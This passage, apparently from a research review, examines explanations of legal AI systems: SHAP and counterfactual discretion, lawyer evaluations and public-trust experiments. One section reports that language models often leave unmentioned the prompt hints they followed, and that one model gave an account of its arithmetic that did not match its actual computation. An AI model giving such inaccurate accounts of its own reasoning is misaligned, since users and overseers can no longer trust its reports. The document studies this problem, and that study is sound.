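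The party also chooses the model. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a patient on whom they agreed. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96% accuracy on breast cancer data, then retrained it on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart.

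Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation, such as "the applicant would have received the loan with €10,000 more income". This makes counterfactuals look safer, but the provider still chooses which of many true ones a person hears. On a credit risk data set, a common type of model had more than 100 valid counterfactuals for each person. A ministry could report that two more mentions of "contract" would have changed a result, and leave out that a different postcode would have too.

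All of these experiments used tables with a few dozen features at most. A legal text classifier with 30,000 overlapping word fragments probably leaves more room to choose among explanations. But a court could reduce that discretion by fixing the method, settings and reference texts in advance, much as the parties in *Da Silva Moore* settled a sampling procedure before the search. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner with the source code could catch deliberate manipulation, but argue that the examiner still couldn't call one reasonable explanation more correct than another, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision.

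Bordt and colleagues advise skipping the explanation. Checking whether an explanation has anything to do with the model requires permission to run the model on new inputs, and an examiner with that permission can test the decisions directly. The hospital-visit experiment supports this, because the test cases revealed a fault that SHAP's scores had hidden. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to interpretable models, though they knew of no research that had tested such models between opposing parties.

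### When an LLM writes its own reasons

A lawyer who asks an LLM to classify a judgment can also ask it to explain its choice, and the explanation will read much better than a list of scored words. But if the instruction asks for the category first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have produced the category. If the model writes its reasoning first, a practice called chain of thought, the reasoning can affect the answer but isn't guaranteed to.

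A common test puts a hint, such as "the answer is C", into the prompt and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. The rest of the time, the reasoning typically gave other grounds for the hinted answer. A registry clerk who adds "this looks like one for the commercial chamber" to the prompt gives the model the same kind of hint.

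Other researchers warn, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, that hint tests can overstate the problem. The models tested have also been replaced several times since. Leaving something out is a lesser fault than inventing a reason, but models do that too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal computation found that it partly used something like a table of remembered sums. Asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one, as taught in school, which was plausible but didn't match what the researchers found.

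Legal research tools often give an LLM documents from a search and ask for an answer with references. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested, outside law, whether a model can identify which document most affected its decision. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each one in turn to check. The model named the correct document on 26% of 200 questions.

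Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran the closest legal test in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They required seven openly available LLMs to name the legal authority behind each verdict, and the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. They then kept the facts and swapped the authority, asking, for example, whether the same events violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (private life) and then Article 3 (torture). Across their tests on human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed 30% to 77% of the time.

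An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the right answer may be "no violation" under both articles. So Sadhu and colleagues also looked at cases where the right answers differ. In a set of confidentiality agreements, each model had 12 such cases. A model that applied the clause correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models changed theirs in 50% to 67% of them.

Ordinary error could explain this, however. The models were only 58% to 77% accurate on the agreements. If a model gets each question right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so its verdict changes in 58%, which is in the middle of the range the researchers found. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models disregarded the clause. But a correct citation proves little here, because the question had already named the authority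 and the models could repeat it without applying it properly.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the answer changed in at most 22% of cases. This is even weaker evidence, since the rest of the excerpt stayed the same and a good lawyer might not need the name. Each test used about 30 cases, and the models had 8 to 70 billion weights, far from the strongest available. In one human rights test, rewording the question without changing its meaning flipped 14% to 23% of the verdicts, a side result that may matter more to a litigant.

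Treating written reasoning as an explanation is nevertheless common. Barez and colleagues used an LLM to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that about 22% treated chain of thought as an account of how the model worked. Three of the 13 papers on law and finance did so.

### True reasons that don't help

In all these tests, researchers have to infer what drove the answer. When a rule-based program makes the decision and an LLM only writes the letter explaining it, the true reasons are known exactly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) used seven such programs, three of them based on American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and had 20 LLMs explain the programs' refusals.

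In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The LLM's letter correctly cited the asset limit but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if changing something it cited could reverse the decision. Of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% failed this test. The strongest commercial models did much better on refusals with several possible reasons, and 92% to 99% of their explanations passed. Even models of this class had more trouble when four or more independent reasons applied. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped the weaker models.

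Checking the letters for accuracy would not have caught the failures. When Arunkumar had an LLM judge whether the reasons were correct, it approved nearly all of them, but a strong LLM found the bad ones when asked whether acting on the letter would work. An agency can check more reliably than either LLM test by changing the cited facts in the application and rerunning its own rules before it sends the letter. A court could test a text classifier's explanation in the same way, by editing the words the explanation cites and classifying the document again.

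## What do lawyers make of the explanations?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless to the lawyer who has to act on it. Several research groups have therefore shown explanations to lawyers and asked whether they were clear or convincing. A few have measured whether the explanations helped people work faster or make better decisions.

### Passages that made no sense

The harshest assessment comes from the legal experts who worked with Namazov and colleagues. Their test used ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. One lawyer read the facts of each case, without the court's conclusion, and marked the passages that supported a violation. Two programs, MaRC and ISR, also marked passages. MaRC had the best faithfulness scores in the same study. ISR applies several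 scoring methods to each document, including LIME and attention weights, and keeps the passages that score highest on a test of how much they affect the classifier's output.

A second lawyer then received all 30 sets of passages and nothing else from the cases. For each set, this lawyer decided whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. Nine of ISR's ten sets failed on both counts, as did seven of MaRC's. This two-case difference could easily be chance.

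Many of the passages were incomprehensible. They included "stated that, based" and a string of bare case numbers, and some broke off just before the key fact. The first lawyer had marked 91 passages, which were whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches, while ISR marked 108 and MaRC 168. MaRC marked about 30% more text than the lawyer did, so the amount of text was not the problem.

A developer could partly fix this by extending each fragment to the full sentence around it. The explanation would be easier to read and more plausible, but less faithful, because it would include words that may have had no effect on the classifier. If MaRC's fragments really are what the classifier relied on, the lawyer's verdict is a criticism of the classifier, which reached an F1 score of 0.77 without using anything a lawyer would call a reason. Namazov and colleagues lean towards this reading. With ten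 cases and one lawyer judging the passages, it is hard to tell how much of the fault lies with the classifier and how much with the explanation methods.

The lawyer in the Spanish study rated the explanations much more favourably, approving at least 74% of the terms in every category. Her task was also much easier, because "seguridad social" is obviously relevant to social security law, whereas no single phrase shows that a trial was unfair.

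### Charts, counterfactuals and rules

In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) asked legal professionals to rate the accuracy of explanations that Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP produced for a classifier of legal texts. A lawyer looking at a heat map can tell whether the colored words look right but not what the network computed, so these ratings measure plausibility. As a pilot for a larger study, the researchers also asked the professionals what qualities they wanted in an AI system for legal decisions and what they understood by "explainable AI".

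In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) mainly studied whether explanations meet the demands of the GDPR. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The specialists played a bank's in-house legal adviser. A random forest with about 82% accuracy had refused loans to two customers, one of whom was a good credit risk. Each specialist saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks features by importance across all customers, and two of three explanations of the individual decision.

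| Explanation | What it shows | Specialists who saw it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | How much each feature matters on average | 9 | Too little about the customer; no help in contesting the refusal |
| Local SHAP | How much each feature counted for this customer | 8 | Divided; inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful |
| DiCE | Two changed versions of the customer who would get the loan | 6 | Helped understanding but left questions; a small majority thought it would help a customer contest the refusal |
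| LORE | A rule behind the refusal and a rule that would reverse it | 4 | From "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible" |

Overall, the specialists found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They preferred explanations of the individual decision to the global chart, and several wanted plain sentences instead of plots. They valued DiCE because a customer could check that the bank had entered the right data and learn what to improve before applying again. One specialist could not see how DiCE would help anyone detect discrimination.

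The LORE result matters most for the argument about interpretable models, because a rule with a threshold is the closest thing in this study to a decision path. Only four people saw it, and they disagreed: one found it clearer than the other explanations, while another thought it too difficult for an ordinary bank customer. This is far too little evidence to show that lawyers would welcome decision paths. The four also specialize in automated decisions, so a litigant would probably find the same rule harder to understand.

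The specialists gave much the same answers about the correct refusal and the mistaken one. One specialist explained that the information required depends on the model, not the result. This makes sense as a legal view, but it means the study doesn't show whether an explanation would help a lawyer notice that a refusal was wrong.

In their questionnaires, the respondents also raised no concern about a conflict of interest between bank and customer, although one interviewee later saw "conflicts in many dimensions". The conflict that worries Bordt and colleagues could hardly arise in this scenario, since State and colleagues assumed that the bank gave honest explanations voluntarily.

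### Why there is no answer key

Researchers could avoid asking for opinions by having a lawyer mark the right passages in advance and counting how many of them an explanation includes, as Chhatwal and Keeling did with emails. This works only if another lawyer would have marked roughly the same passages.

Suppose an applicant complains that a civil case took nine years. One lawyer marks the paragraphs with the case's start and end dates, because the complaint is about length. Another marks the paragraphs describing three years in which the court did nothing, because the state is responsible for that delay. Both choices are defensible. If each lawyer marks eight paragraphs and four are the same, a program that copies the first lawyer exactly scores 100% against the first and 50% against the second.

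*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) classifies the causes of such disagreement in work on court outcomes. The law may allow several interpretations. The experts may not know exactly what the applicant alleged, or the facts may be so long and repetitive that experts pick different mentions of the same event. Two experts may expect different outcomes and so look for different support, or one may already know the case and what the court thought of it. The researchers measured some of these causes with variables such as whether the judges' vote was split, and expected experts to agree less where these were present. If they are right, an answer key is least reliable for contested cases, where a litigant most needs a good explanation.

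Agreeing on how to judge a passage takes work. Before the main test, four legal experts working with Namazov and colleagues went through twelve pilot cases in four rounds. They labelled the cases separately, met to settle their differences and rewrote the guidelines, partly to define when a passage "supports" a conclusion. The main test covered ten cases, and the expert work for the whole study cost thousands of euros.

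Researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two lawyers each approve half of 100 explanations, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

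Because experts are expensive, Namazov and colleagues also tried three small LLMs, with 7 to 8 billion weights, as judges of the same 30 sets of passages. The best kappa between an LLM and the second lawyer was 0.29, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.57, so the LLM may have done no better than chance. A current model might do better, but it would still need to be compared with lawyers, and the extent to which lawyers agree with each other limits how well any judge can be shown to do.

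Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, points out that there is no universal criterion for a useful or acceptable explanation, and describes legal tasks that need different forms of explanation. A clerk correcting a routing error wants to know which words caused it, while an appellant wants to know which argument failed.

### High marks for written reasons

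Explanations written by LLMs are at least readable, and lawyers have rated some of them very highly. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether an Indian appeal succeeded and writes an explanation under fixed headings: facts, legal issues, applicable law, reasoning and conclusion. Three practising advocates with seven to eight years' experience rated 25 explanations from each of four LLMs from 1 to 5. The ratings for "linking" measure how well the explanation connects the facts to the predicted outcome.

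| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |

The advocates agreed with each other fairly well, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.70. But raters can agree that a text is clear even when it is wrong, and the guidelines for linking covered only whether the explanation supported the *predicted* decision. GPT-4o mini's score of 4.96 means that, if the advocates gave whole-number ratings, at most three of their 75 were below 5. The system got about one prediction in five wrong. If the 25 sampled cases were typical, about five had wrong predictions, and at least 12 of the 15 ratings for those were 5s. This is only an estimate, because Nair and Anish do not report separate scores for wrong predictions, but it suggests that an explanation can score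 high on linking even when the prediction is wrong.

The system also has access to the ruling it is meant to predict. It extracts the court's determinations from the case document, uses them to summarize the ruling, and then compares the ruling with what the appellant wanted. The explanation is therefore closer to a structured summary of a finished judgment than to reasons for a forecast. The ratings are decent evidence that lawyers find such a summary useful, but they are little evidence about a tool that would have to explain a prediction before any judge had ruled.

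Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *NyayaRAG*, make it possible to see what happens when less of the answer is available. They gave Llama-3.1-8B different amounts of material about Indian Supreme Court cases, and legal experts scored samples of its explanations from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness. These are the results for cases with a single outcome:

| Material given to the model | Correct predictions | Expert score | Kappa among experts |
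|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the judgment and the statutes it cites | 67% | 5.5 | 0.51 |
| Summary of the judgment | 62% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Facts only | 51% | 4.5 | 0.34 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 51% | 3.9 | 0.29 |

The summaries were supposed to include the court's ruling. In the last two rows, which are closer to a real forecast, the model did about as well as a coin toss, and the experts liked its explanations least and agreed less about them. Even the highest average rating was only at the midpoint of the scale.

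Lawyers' ratings differed from some automatic scores. In the *Vichara* tests, Qwen2.5-7B came first on most measures of word overlap with expert-written explanations, but the advocates put it last or nearly last on all three criteria. An LLM judge did better in the *NyayaRAG* tests, where GPT-4o mini ranked the different combinations of material in almost the same order as the experts. Ranking combinations is easier than judging a single explanation, because errors on individual texts tend to cancel out when scores are averaged.

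### What litigants ask for

People who have lost a case want something other than a well-organized summary. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people in China who had been involved in legal proceedings but had no legal training, and interviewed six of them. The judgments the participants had struggled with came from human judges, so their answers describe what lay readers need from any legal decision.

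Half of those surveyed rated their court judgment as difficult to understand. About 70% had trouble with the parts about which evidence the court accepted, and nearly as many with the statutes and the court's reasoning. One man wanted to know why the judge had found his screenshots of money transfers insufficient, but the general AI tool he tried explained legal terms instead. A list of terms such as "hipotecario" and "clausula abusivo" would not have helped him either. A woman who had won a claim for unpaid wages said that if an AI interprets a judgment, "it must pinpoint the exact line in the original judgment text."

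Her request is modest, and it is easy to check whether it has been met. The line shows whether the judgment supports the AI's statement, but not how the AI arrived at it, which she had not asked to know. OLGA's links in Stuttgart work on the same principle.

Chen and colleagues built a reading tool with such links, a timeline and a chart of the evidence. They tested it on 16 other lay readers, each of whom read one theft judgment with the tool and another as a plain PDF. The average reading task took 10.4 minutes with the tool and 14.7 with the PDF. Readers' ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.95 to 5.45 out of 7. Their scores on questions about the judgment rose only from 7.75 to 8.81 out of 10, and the margin of error on that gain included zero. The test establishes that readers felt they understood much more with the tool. It may also have improved their comprehension by a point,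 but 16 people are too few to show it.

Afterwards the same readers went through a third judgment using the PDF and a chatbot, DeepSeek. One said they would not have known what to ask without the earlier reading. The readers rated how easy it was to verify what they had read at 5.5 out of 7 for the plain PDF, 4.6 for the tool and 3.6 for the chatbot. The chatbot's score is only roughly comparable with the others, because readers always used it last and on a different case. They rated the tool's account harder to verify than the judgment itself, even though the tool linked to the exact passages, and one complained that a link sometimes opened several passages.

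### Do lawyers work faster or decide better?

How people feel about an explanation may not match how well they perform with it, which is a reason to measure their performance on a task both with and without the explanation. Three studies did this with highlighted text and got different results.

In *Towards Explainable AI* (2021), Milda Norkute and colleagues had reviewers check a neural network's summaries of legal documents, either without highlights or with one of two kinds that marked where the summary came from. Reviewers were significantly faster than without highlights when the highlights came from the network's attention scores, but not when a separate attribution method produced them. According to Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (2023), the highlights also increased legal professionals' trust that the summary was correct.

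In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Karl Branting and colleagues used attention scores to highlight the important text in cases whose outcome a network had predicted. In a test with 61 people, the highlighting did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions. The researchers then proposed a different approach, which uses regularities in how decisions are written to find patterns that could support an explanation in legal terms.

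Nielsen and colleagues studied where people look, using the kind of highlights Norkute's team had tested. They had 206 students from nine American law schools each read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. All had a machine-written summary, and one randomly chosen group also had highlights in the complaint. Every second, the software recorded which lines were on the screen.

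Students with and without highlights divided their time across each document in almost the same way. At any point in a complaint, the groups differed by only about four percentage points in the share of their reading time they had used. In one complaint, about fraud in a company, students with highlights read at a steadier pace. Nielsen and colleagues find the overall result reassuring because the students didn't hand over their judgment to the machine. The result is also consistent with students ignoring the highlights, which would mean the highlights neither harmed nor helped them.

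Differences between the tasks may explain why only Norkute's reviewers sped up. Someone checking a summary needs to find its source, which the highlights mark. The highlights are much less useful to a student answering other questions about the complaint, or to someone deciding a case, where the decisive fact may be one the model did not use.

The designs of these studies limit what they can show:

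| Study | People judging or using the explanations | What the researchers measured | Comparison without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namazov and colleagues | 1 lawyer | Whether passages support a violation | No |
| State and colleagues | 9 specialists | Opinions on clarity and legal adequacy | No |
| Nair and Anish | 3 advocates | Ratings of clarity, linking and usefulness | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 lay readers | Time, comprehension score, own sense of understanding | Yes |
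| *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* | 61 people | Speed and accuracy of decisions | Yes |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 206 law students | Where and when they read | Yes |

The studies with practising lawyers or specialists are small and collect opinions, while the larger ones used students or a general group of participants. Only the test with 61 people measured whether explaining a legal prediction made decisions more accurate. It found no clear gain, though a test of that size could have missed a small improvement.

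Document review would be a good place to run a larger test. According to *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Ankura has built its method for showing relevant passages into a product that lawyers have used in hundreds of matters. Each reviewer makes hundreds of decisions, and a senior lawyer can decide the right answer for each document without seeing the classifier's output. If 20 reviewers each marked 500 documents, half of them with the suggested passage and half without, Ankura would have 10,000 decisions to compare for speed and accuracy. The sample should include documents that the classifier got wrong, because otherwise reviewers who always agreed with it would look as accurate as those who read carefully.

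## Do explanations make people trust court decisions made with AI?

Several research teams have tested whether an explanation makes people more willing to accept a court ruling made with the help of AI. In most of these experiments, members of the public read about an invented case and rate it.

### Explaining an unfavourable ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, one group read a process explanation of how the AI worked, another read an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third read no explanation.

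| Rating on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

A rise of 1.4 points is large for an explanation of a few lines. But if 4 is the neutral point of the scale, the headline claim that people trust these decisions once someone explains them is too strong. The explanations moved people from distrust to roughly neutral on reliability, and affective trust stayed below neutral. Even with an explanation, the average participant was more inclined to appeal than not.

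The two kinds of explanation differed by only 0.13 points on intention to appeal. With about 286 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. Whether the difference is real matters to courts because they can write a general explanation of a classifier once, while explaining individual results takes new work in each case and is hard to do accurately for a large forest of decision trees.

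The researchers attribute the effect to procedural justice, the idea that people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by whether they win. Feeling respected was the strongest driver, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them.

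This share is less certain than the rise itself, because the researchers could randomly assign explanations but not feelings of respect. People who think well of courts will probably report feeling more respected and more trusting whatever they read, which makes respect look more influential than it is.

### When fewer appeals are a loss

Appeals let courts correct their mistakes, so the lower intention to appeal may be a problem, although the press release presents it as good news. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish two reasons for letting litigants contest a decision: it helps to correct errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but discourages them from appealing could serve their dignity while leaving more errors uncorrected.

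Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Suppose also that explaining the rulings reduces the share of losers who appeal from 50% to 40%, whether the ruling was right or wrong. The court then receives 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but 10 people accept a wrong ruling they would otherwise have challenged. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what those 10 people lost. A better explanation would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones, because it would show people where the court had made a mistake.

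The Dublin groups read different explanations, but the experiment did not vary whether the ruling was right, so it cannot show which of these happened. Someone who wants to correct an error probably needs the outcome explanation, since a general description of the AI rarely reveals a mistake in a particular case.

### Human and AI judges

The Dublin study compared AI-assisted rulings with each other, while *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) compared human judges with algorithms that decide cases alone. Its first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 American participants, chosen to match the national population. Each participant read one story in which John Smith, aged 25, loses. He is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, kept in jail before his trial for possessing marijuana with intent to distribute, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after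 a bank teller dies of a heart attack during his robbery.

The stories varied at random in who decided the case, whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. In a hearing before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An interpretable decision used a flowchart, much like a decision tree, with a criterion to check at each stage, so that John or anyone else could repeat the reasoning and see how a changed fact would affect the result. If the decision was not interpretable, nobody could describe in simple terms how it was made.

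Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

| Change in the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

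These are the best figures available on whether openness about a model's steps affects the public's view of a court. The effect is real but modest. The researchers' analysis of the second experiment also shows how it combines with the type of judge:

$$\text{fairness} = 4.60 - 0.54A + 0.34I - 0.08AI$$

Here $A$ is 1 if an algorithm decides and 0 if a human does, and $I$ is 1 if the decision is interpretable and 0 if it isn't. An uninterpretable algorithm scores 4.06, an interpretable algorithm 4.32, and an uninterpretable human 4.60. Making the algorithm interpretable therefore closes about half of its gap with an uninterpretable human. The last term, −0.08, is too small to distinguish from zero, so interpretability seems to help human judges about as much as it helps algorithms.

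A hearing and interpretability together raise the fairness rating by nearly 0.6 points, about as much as using an algorithm instead of a human judge lowers it. Participants therefore rated an algorithm with both roughly as fair as a human with neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". That comparison might fit a small claim that a busy court would otherwise decide on paper, but it hardly fits a criminal trial, and a human judge who also holds a hearing and gives clear reasons is again rated fairer than the algorithm.

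The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. In the first experiment's figures, the algorithm that gave John the maximum prison sentence scored about 4.4, and the human arbitrator who refused his refund scored about 3.6. The researchers suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Readers may also have sided more readily with a customer than with a bank robber.

### Why people mark the algorithm down

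Participants said how accurate they thought the decision-maker was, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to put his case. The study then estimated how much of the algorithm's 0.59-point disadvantage in this analysis each belief accounted for.

| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the fairness gap |
|---|---|
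| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John's chance to voice his arguments | 2.0% |

Doubts about competence account for more than half of the gap, even though the story described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate. If that is right, a court could narrow the gap by publishing good evidence of a tool's accuracy, which does not require an interpretable model. As with the Dublin figure for respect, these shares call for caution because they rest on assumptions that the researchers say they cannot verify, although the researchers did adjust for each person's prior trust in legal authorities.

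The two results are compatible. The Dublin study examined why an explanation raises trust, and the American one examined why people think less of an algorithm. A litigant could doubt a program's accuracy and still feel better about the court for explaining it.

### A human who signs off

Courts in Europe and the United States mostly use AI to advise people who keep the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this arrangement with 7,651 participants, again using stories about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. NJB's announcement of a seminar on the work, under the same title, adds that the human's review was either thorough or brief.

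Participants again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. Adding a human with final authority removed the gap, even when the human barely looked at the case. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a court makes a faulty algorithm acceptable to the public by having an official approve its recommendations without checking them.

This finding applies to the routing and sorting tools courts already use. An appellant in Paris cannot tell whether the lawyer who confirmed the choice of chamber read the brief or just accepted the program's proposal. The Cour de cassation's staff do check the proposals, but if the court dropped most of that checking and kept the signature, public opinion would probably stay the same. Surveys of perceived fairness are therefore a poor way to find out whether human oversight works. Sargeant's (2026) review for the Nuffield Foundation,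 *Artificial intelligence & justice*, found no evaluation of a working UK system that had examined whether oversight was effective.

The human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, a difference that a court would miss if it measured only average opinion. Perhaps people who expect unfair treatment from courts are less reassured by the presence of a judge, though the experiments do not establish this.

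Other evidence suggests that a human reviewer does not always restore confidence. Sargeant reports that even limited use of AI as an assistant in tribunals may reduce the public's sense of fairness and dignity. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which people rated algorithmic decisions as fairer when a human oversaw them, but rated decisions made by a human alone as fairer still. The 2026 experiments are much larger than most in this field, which is a reason to give them more weight, but their results may not hold for every court.

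### Reasons that fit the person

The American participants learned that someone could understand the decision, but they did not read any reasons for it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed the reasons to 4,250 participants who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read three stories about public authorities, in which an Afghan asylum seeker asks to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother applies for a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate in business psychology applies for a master's programme in psychology.

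A human or an automated system made the decisions, and each participant saw one of five kinds of reasoning. The example below applies all five kinds to the student, using invented wording and numbers.

| Kind of reasoning | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| None | We have rejected your application. |
| Placebo | We have rejected your application under the applicable regulations. |
| Abstract rule | We have rejected your application. Applicants need 90 credits in psychology. |
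| Causal | The same, and: You have 60 credits, so you do not qualify. |
| Counterfactual | The same rule, and: With 30 more credits, we would have admitted you. |

People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones overall, as in the American experiments. Reasons that dealt with the individual case raised the ratings compared with both no reasons and more formal reasons. They raised ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, which narrowed the gap and in some cases effectively closed it.

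That last result is the most useful one for designers of court software, but also the least certain. Henning and Langenbach predicted that individual reasons would help, but they didn't predict whether reasons would help machines more than people, and they call that part of their analysis largely exploratory. The result also differs from the American finding that interpretability helped both about equally. The American study told people that they could work out the reasons, while Henning and Langenbach gave people the reasons, which may help a machine more.

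The reasons in the stories were also easy to accept. A missing qualification is a sensible ground for rejecting a student, and the reader had no cause to doubt that it was the true one. Ms Ruiz's counterfactual reason is that fewer mentions of "contract" would have changed the category. Like the reasons that did well in Germany, it is about her own case, but she might find it absurd and trust the court less for giving it. Henning and Langenbach state that their study did not use a counterfactual explanation from an actual AI tool. They wrote stylised reasons that would suit a human or a machine equally well.

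The Vigo program's sentence falls between these two categories. It names words from one judgment, so it is more specific than a reference to the applicable regulations, but it gives no rule or threshold. The German results can't show which category its effect would be closer to.

### Where people don't prefer humans

People don't always rate decisions made by algorithms as less fair than human ones. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair governance with humans and machines* studied predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Decisions based on algorithms alone got the lowest fairness scores, partly because of people's beliefs about accuracy, as in the American study. But the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* also includes experiments that found no difference, and one on university admissions in which people rated the algorithm as fairer than humans.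 Another experiment found no overall difference across media, health and judicial decisions, but people considered algorithms fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice.

Such results suggest that people do not always start out distrusting AI in court, so explanations may not always be needed to overcome distrust. A person who expects a judge to be prejudiced or careless may prefer the program.

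Locci and Massoni (2025) used a public good game, in which players choose how much to put into a common fund that benefits everybody, and anyone who holds back gains at the others' expense. Either a human or an algorithm punished those who broke the rules. Rule-breakers preferred the algorithm when the violation was significant and they did not know how severe the penalty would be. People considered penalties from either source about equally fair, except that a human who chose a milder penalty seemed fairer.

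A game has an advantage over a story because the players have done something and face a penalty for it. But it is still very different from a court. No one presents evidence, and a player's guilt is never in doubt, whereas many real disputes are about whether someone is guilty.

### From imagined cases to real litigants

An experiment with stories can show that a particular feature changes people's ratings. Participants are randomly assigned to read different versions, so a difference in ratings between large groups must come from the feature. Researchers can also test arrangements that no court would risk, such as an algorithm that sentences people by itself. The samples can be large enough to detect a 0.3-point change in ratings.

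We learn much less from such experiments about how litigants behave. Participants can say they would appeal without consequences, but a real appellant faces fees, a deadline and perhaps another year of worry. Real appellants also often have a lawyer who advises them on their chances, and a lawyer's belief that the appeal will succeed may influence the decision far more than the appellant's feelings about an explanation.

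The 1.4-point rise in Dublin also comes from an artificial comparison between an explanation and none at all. European judges must give reasons, so a real litigant would usually read those whether or not the court explained its software. A paragraph about a classifier at the end of a ten-page judgment might add very little, and some litigants would never reach it. Even in the American experiments, where the whole story was short, about 13% of participants could not correctly recall how the decision-maker had reached the result.

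Participants also had no reason to distrust the system. The American stories described the algorithm as very accurate. A litigant who has just lost has no such assurance and may see an explanation as an excuse.

Studies of people whose own cases involved AI would address these problems, but Sargeant found none in the UK. Of the 45 tools she mapped, only a small minority had a public evaluation, and evaluators tended to ask staff about time saved. Sargeant accepts that experiments on attitudes offer early insight but says they cannot replace evidence from people who have been through the process.

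None of the experiments above used an explanation from a real legal text classifier, such as a decision path, a list of weighted words or the Vigo program's explanatory sentence. So the claim that hiding interpretable models undermines trust has only indirect support, mainly from the American participants who gave a flowchart an extra 0.3 points without seeing it.

A court could test this more directly using records it already keeps. It could add an explanation to a randomly chosen half of the decisions in which it used a classifier, then compare how many people in each half appealed and how many of them won. If explanations only pacify people, fewer people should appeal, but about the same share of appeals should succeed. If explanations help people recognise a bad decision, a larger share of appeals should succeed.

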